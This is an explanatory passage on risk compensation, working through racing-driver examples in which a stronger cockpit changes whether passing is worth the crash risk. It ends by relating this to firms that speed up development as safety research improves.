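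Suppose, for example, that a racing driver can gain 5 points by trying to pass a rival, but the attempt has a one-in-ten chance of causing a crash. If the driver would lose 60 points in a crash, the average loss is 6 points and the attempt isn't worth making. A stronger cockpit reduces the loss in a crash to 30 points, so the average loss falls to 3 and the driver tries to pass. If the rival has the same cockpit and also loses 30 points in a crash, the safety improvement has created 6 points of expected harm where there was none before.

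The cockpit could just as easily have helped. If a crash had lost the driver 40 points to begin with, the driver would already have been trying to pass, because the average loss of 4 points was less than the gain of 5. A cockpit that halved the loss would then have halved the harm without leading to more attempts. Safety equipment encourages risk most among drivers who were only just holding back.

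Accidents and injuries can also move in opposite directions. Suppose a season has 10 crashes and a driver is hurt in one out of five, giving 2 injuries. If new equipment cuts the chance of injury to one in twenty but drivers respond by crashing 15 times, the average number of injuries falls to 0.75. The drivers are better off, but there are 50 per cent more wrecked cars and more chances for debris to reach the crowd, which the equipment does not protect.

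If passing earned nothing, the driver would stay behind whichever cockpit the car had. A stronger cockpit would then reduce the harm from crashes with other causes, such as a burst tyre, without making it worthwhile to risk new ones. A rule-maker who plans both changes therefore has a reason to remove the gain from passing before strengthening the cockpit, or at least at the same time.

The same trade-off appears in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where evenly matched firms facing a high risk keep to the pace of safety research. When safety research improves, the firms use the whole improvement to develop faster, so the risk stays the same. Similarly, a car company could install software that blocks dangerous manoeuvres, then set its cars to leave smaller gaps and rely on the software to catch mistakes.
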